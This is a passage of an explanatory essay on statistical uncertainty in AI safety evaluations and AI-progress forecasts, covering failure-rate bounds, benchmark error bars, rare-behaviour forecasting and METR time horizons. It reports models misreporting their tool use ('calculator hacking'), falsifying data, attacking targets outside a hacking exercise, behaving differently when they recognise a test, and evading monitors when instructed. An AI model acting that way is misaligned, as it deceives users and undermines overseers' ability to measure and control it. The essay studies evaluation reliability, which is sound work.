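After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The bound assumes that the grader, often another language model, detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also assumes that the prompts' results are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 questions, each worded ten ways, and the ten versions of a question always pass or fail together, the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

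Exchangeability alone guarantees very little at this scale. If exactly one of the 1,000 tests and ten million uses fails, there is a 99.99% chance that the failure occurs in use.

### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to report how precise such scores are. The usual method is a normal approximation. If a model answers a share p̂ of N questions correctly, the standard error is

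SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N),

and the 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. The central limit theorem justifies this when there are many independent questions.

This works well with thousands of questions, but many newer benchmarks have only tens or hundreds, because questions written and checked by experts are expensive (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). The table shows several 95% intervals for a benchmark of 50 questions.

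| Method | 49 of 50 correct | 50 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 94.1–101.9% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 89.5–99.6% | 92.9–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 89.4–99.95% | 92.9–100% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 89.6–99.5% | 93.0–99.95% |

The normal interval for 49 correct answers includes impossible scores, and for a perfect score it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy p, not from the observed score. It contains every p for which

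|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

The Wilson interval for 49 correct answers out of 50 includes a true accuracy of 90%. At that accuracy, the standard error is 4.2 points, so the observed 98% is less than two standard errors above 90%. The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10%, but the normal interval excludes any rate above 6%.

A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 36% chance of answering all 50 questions correctly, in which case the normal interval misses the true value. The normal interval therefore covers the true value only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall in their simulations, where nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions covered 92.5%. But they averaged over true accuracies from 0 to 100%, and the normal approximation is worst near 0 and 100%, where safety test results usually fall.

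Related questions cause another problem, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller suggested a clustered standard error. For each pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the variance. With few questions, this correction is unreliable too. Suppose the 50 questions cover ten passages, with five questions on each. With 49 correct, the correction slightly reduces the standard error, from 1.98 to 1.90 points, because a single wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether wrong answers come in groups. If answers about the same passage had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 questions would provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows for differences in difficulty between passages.

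All these intervals are for the model's average accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. They are not prediction intervals for its failure rate in deployment, where the prompts are different.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The 3/n bound uses only whether each output was a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that gets more information from each prompt. Language models choose words partly at random, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. The chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many outputs or, if the behaviour is producing one specific text, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. The calculation works even if the text would appear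 only once in a billion outputs.

If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few prompts with much higher probabilities, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 in the river section. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

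In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by a constant factor, where p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it should shrink to 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably never have produced it.

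With ten scores, the slope of the line has a standard error of at least 32% if the scores are independent. Changing the slope by 32% moves the forecast to one in 650 or one in 11,000, depending on the direction.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They had another model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured the probability that the tested model would produce a specific harmful answer or a key word in it. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. With each one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

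The forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and for up to 500,000 when estimating the chance of at least one bad output. The simpler method used for comparison fits a normal curve to all the scores. The table converts the average logarithmic errors into factors, so 10 means that forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Normal curve |
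|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful answers | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, harmful answers (1,000 tested) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 tested) | 20 | 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The normal curve gives poor forecasts because the many ordinary prompts determine its shape, while the forecast depends on the few extreme ones. It also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

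The tail method's errors seem to have a fat tail. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. A developer could treat a factor of ten either way as a rough 72% interval, but a 95% interval would have to be far wider.

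In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time.

The most important limit they give is that the method assumes test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In deployment, attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and users find new uses for it. Small differences in prompts can greatly change how often a model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model worked on simulated hacking exercises. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Reweighting, as in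 the section on economic series, could correct for a known change in how common each kind of prompt is, but not for a kind of prompt missing from the test.

Jones and colleagues also note that their forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test, and that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model acts in other settings. They extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would require extrapolating by six.

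Importance sampling is another way to estimate very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, samples from it, and weights each harmful output by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe model's outputs are harmful, and each of those is 50,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the real one, the estimate is 0.5/50,000, or 1 in 100,000. A few hundred samples might be enough, whereas sampling the real model directly would take hundreds of thousands. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such methods cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if they are severe.

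### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of a new model's failure rates with the rates measured after release. To make the forecasts, OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 categories of failure, and the share of replies with each kind of failure became the forecast. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations.

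They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
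| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast.

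OpenAI's usual tests consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models fail. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. Three of the tests' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the results couldn't show a change.

A simpler method is to predict that each failure will be as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the other 9, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

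The split conformal rule can turn these 20 errors into prediction intervals. The table shows the factor, calculated from the published rates, by which to multiply and divide a forecast to get the ends of its interval.

| Forecast | Median error | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Same rate as the previous model | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

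A simulated forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies would have a 90% interval from about 6 to 71. For a 95% interval, the rule uses the largest error, which is for calculator hacking. The nine largest errors were all underestimates, so most misses would probably be the dangerous kind, where the actual rate is above the interval. The 20 categories also share the same conversations and software, so their errors provide less information than 20 independent errors would.

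The GPT-5.4 forecasts were only partly made in advance. Williams and colleagues filed a first set before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed a second set before looking at the results. The first set did not score significantly better than forecasts based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The final comparison, which included corrections made after the results were known, gave p = 0.047.

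### From one model version to the next

Williams and colleagues published forecasts for nine categories of disallowed content across all three releases, so we can test whether errors on the first two predict the size of errors on the third. The 18 errors for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 give a 90% interval that extends a factor of 4.0 either side of the forecast, and all nine GPT-5.4 rates fell inside it. The 80% interval extends a factor of 2.3 either side, and eight of the nine fell inside. This is encouraging, but nine related outcomes are too few to measure coverage. A factor of 4.0 would have been far too small for calculator hacking, so errors for one kind of failure may be of little use in predicting errors for another.

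The conversations caused less error than expected. To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies in real conversations. Even with the same model and prompts, the simulated failure rates sometimes differed greatly from the real ones, mainly because the simulation didn't accurately reproduce the live system and its tools. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

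Fixing the simulation makes the old error record less relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the median error from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations fell to a factor of 1.2, but the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The factor of 1.2 also leaves out any error from changes in what users ask, so it is too small to use as the error of a forecast for a new model.

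Older conversations give some idea of how much those changes matter. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023–24. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, which are rare in the old chats. A developer has the same problem even with last week's conversations if the next model can do a new kind of work.

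A new version can also fail in a way that has no past record. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have discovered it before release. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The 3/n bound would be 0.0004%, but they claimed to rule out only rates above about 0.003%. Their limit is higher because they assumed that the search needs at least ten examples to detect a behaviour and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 7% chance of appearing in that sample.

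### Models that recognise a test

Aircraft position errors don't depend on whether anyone is measuring them, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share a of the test prompts and never fails on those. If recognition is unrelated to how risky a prompt is, a true failure rate r appears in the results as

(1 − a) × r.

If a is 10%, the true rate is only 1.1 times the measured one. If a is 99%, it is 100 times as high.

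Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It identified 98.9–100% of conventional test runs as tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider the possibility during other tasks. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in at most 27% of runs in any group of such tests. In simulated deployments, all the measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, which is a strong argument for testing on real conversations.

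That advantage may be shrinking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 for Sol, a 53% reduction. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

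Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such awareness gave a similar reduction, 57%. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the difference, but the check misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. The simple formula also fails if the tasks that models recognise are mostly the riskiest ones. The 9.6% could then include many of the cases where Astra would otherwise have failed.

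Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41–51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

Neither model received a highest-severity flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the true rate on such tasks could still be as high as one in 18,000. This bound assumes that the monitor catches every case and that the model behaves as it would in real use, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Running ten times as many tests without such a flag would make the bound ten times smaller, but it wouldn't make either assumption more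 likely to be true.

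## Forecasts of AI progress

Someone forecasting what AI models will be able to do next year has only a handful of past outcomes to learn from, whereas a developer can run thousands of tests on a model before release. These outcomes also tend to be correlated, because the leading companies train their models in similar ways and one advance can make dozens of forecasts too low at once.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

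In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

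| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
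| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About $65 billion |
| Year in which AI solves an open maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

In August 2025, Todd forecast AI progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming. Todd made these forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, and was more bullish than most. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI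 would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

Three of the five outcomes Todd formally forecast fell inside his stated intervals, and his forecasts for the other two were much too low. Five outcomes are too few to tell much about coverage. If the outcomes were independent, correct 90% intervals would miss at least two of the five 8% of the time, and correct 50% intervals would do so 81% of the time.

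Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes the errors look more one-sided than they are. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December may already be too low in September, but nobody can know it was too high until the year ends. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, for example, may still prove too high.

### Records that lean less

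In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its later assessment, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 questions with known outcomes. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

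The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So they weren't cautious about all new technology, and a correction learned from their AI forecasts would have made their climate forecasts worse.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual best score of 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by almost half, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

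AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September 2026, it had settled five of the "loudest" predictions about AI, and only one had come true. The other four, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, all predicted too much progress too soon. But a collection of the most dramatic claims will naturally include many that were too optimistic. To correct a new forecast, a forecaster needs errors that similar people made on similar questions.

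### Errors on a log-odds scale

Percentage points are an awkward unit for errors in a score that can't exceed 100%. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was 62 points too low, and adding 62 points to a new forecast of 50% gives 112%. The log-odds scale avoids this, much as logarithms kept energy prices above zero. It converts a score p to

ln(p/(1 − p)),

so 32% becomes −0.75, 50% becomes 0 and 94% becomes 2.75. Todd's error is then 3.5 units. Adding it to a forecast of 50% and converting back gives

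1/(1 + e^(−3.5)) = 97%.

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10% to 20% (0.71 and 0.81 units), which Todd had not fully appreciated. A rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20 units. The scale is less trustworthy near 100% because it magnifies small differences there. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, even a perfect model will score only 95%.

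| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error, points | Error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (survey) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath (survey) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| OSWorld (survey) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| Cybench (survey) | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.03 |
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% | 94% | +62 | +3.51 |

One past error isn't enough to set a useful interval. Under the conformal rule, the interval could extend 3.5 units on either side of a forecast of 50%, from 3% to 97%, but even if the errors were exchangeable, that interval would have only a 50% chance of containing the outcome. With the normal approximation, if errors average zero, the correction for estimating the standard deviation from a single error raises the multiplier for a 90% interval from 1.645 to 6.3. The interval is then ±22 units, which includes every score a model could realistically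 get.

Moving the centre to 97% treats the whole miss as a lasting bias, although some or all of it may have been bad luck. It also leaves no other error from which to set the interval's width.

The four survey errors are enough for an 80% conformal interval, which runs from 26% to 74% for a forecast of 50%. Adding Todd's error widens it to 3–97%. Neither interval is reliable. The survey forecasts were made about a year ahead, and Todd's was made 16 months ahead. The four survey outcomes also come from models available by the end of 2025, so one advance could have shifted all four together, whereas Todd's outcome came from later models.

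### Moving the centre

If forecasts tend to be too high or too low, widening an interval equally on both sides wastes much of the extra width. Shifting its centre to correct for the bias is more efficient, provided the bias persists.

Suppose one surprise in each period moves every forecast by the same amount. Over many periods the surprises average zero and have variance σ², and successive surprises have a correlation r. A forecaster who makes no correction has a mean squared error of σ². One who adds the whole of the last surprise to the next forecast has a mean squared error of

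2σ²(1 − r),

which is an improvement only if r is above 0.5. The best correction is to add r times the last surprise, which reduces the mean squared error to σ²(1 − r²). With r = 0.3, the full correction makes the mean squared error 40% larger, while the partial correction makes it 9% smaller. This may be why correcting energy projections for past bias usually made them worse.

Many questions from the same period don't help much in estimating r. If 20 forecasts have independent errors that are equally likely to be high or low, the chance that all 20 are too low is about one in a million, so such a result would be strong evidence of bias. If one surprise pushes all 20 in the same direction, the chance is one in two, and the 20 errors provide only as much information as one. Even if the correlation between each pair is 0.8, the 20 errors estimate the average error only as well as 1.2 independent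 errors would.

Todd's explanation suggests that the correction worked for a while. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a midpoint between the old and new trends. Todd corrected this by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

Other forecasters updated in one direction and then the other. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave the lack of unusually fast progress that year as a reason to expect full automation of AI research to come later. Several models in a row then beat expectations, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported an update towards faster progress.

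### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes perhaps the best-known trend in AI progress. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure behind it, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where "length" is how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the staff run each model six times on each task and fit a logistic curve. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

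1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR computes its published intervals with a bootstrap. It randomly redraws groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the runs, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval reflects uncertainty in measuring one existing model, so it is not a prediction interval for the next model.

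It also treats the human times as exact, although METR calculates most of them from a few successful attempts and estimates others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged.

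Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The table extends both trends from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025.

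| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.7 hours | 6.2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.9 hours | 10 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 12 hours | 49 hours | About a work week |

The first two reported figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the third from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The faster trend was much closer for the last two models. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at Faisal's reported doubling time of 3.6 months. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks in November 2026, so the figure for GPT-6 Astra isn't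 strictly comparable with the others.

Many forecasters expected the slower trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the expert panel's median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

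METR's staff also gave a low forecast. In an informal poll quoted on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, ten of them put the probability that the 50% time horizon would exceed 32 hours by the end of 2026 at 29% on average.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for that date, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the November figure is at the top of the original range and far below the new guess. Better models may still appear before the end of the year, but so far the correction looks too large.

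The trend also mostly covers tasks that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff thought none of the model-designed evaluations were useful. Errors in forecasting programming ability may be a poor guide to errors in forecasting research judgement.

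### Extending the trend or reasoning from causes

One response to the recent misses is to centre the interval on the faster trend and widen it. Starting from 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months gives a horizon of about 400 hours a year later, while a return to doubling every seven months gives about 130. The 2022 tournament gives some support for this approach, because individual forecasters did not beat simple trend extrapolation across the 38 questions, though many of those questions were about things that change slowly.

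The opposing view is that the record is too short and comes from a different regime, before AI did much of the work of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

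If time horizons grew at twice their recent rate, without further acceleration, 40 hours would become about 4,000 in a year. The interval of 1.3 to 3 times the recent rate gives a range of 800 to 41,000 hours. Reasoning from causes can produce a much wider interval than extending the trend, here with a centre ten times as high.

The evidence for this acceleration is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's public trend doesn't clearly show the acceleration, since the doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the roughly 3.5 months that Redwood Research gives for 2025. However, a trend fitted to several years of data would respond slowly to an acceleration, and Anthropic's internal models may be ahead of its public ones.

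Other causal arguments point to slower progress. *METR Time Horizons*, written when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizable share of computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November 2026, but it could still slow in 2027.

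Even causal models often depend on past trends. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power it would take to automate coding. For a forecast one year ahead, the recent trend is a reasonable centre, and the causal evidence is a reason to extend the interval much further upwards than downwards. Forecasters have to judge how much further, because the record contains no errors from a period when AI was doing most of the research.
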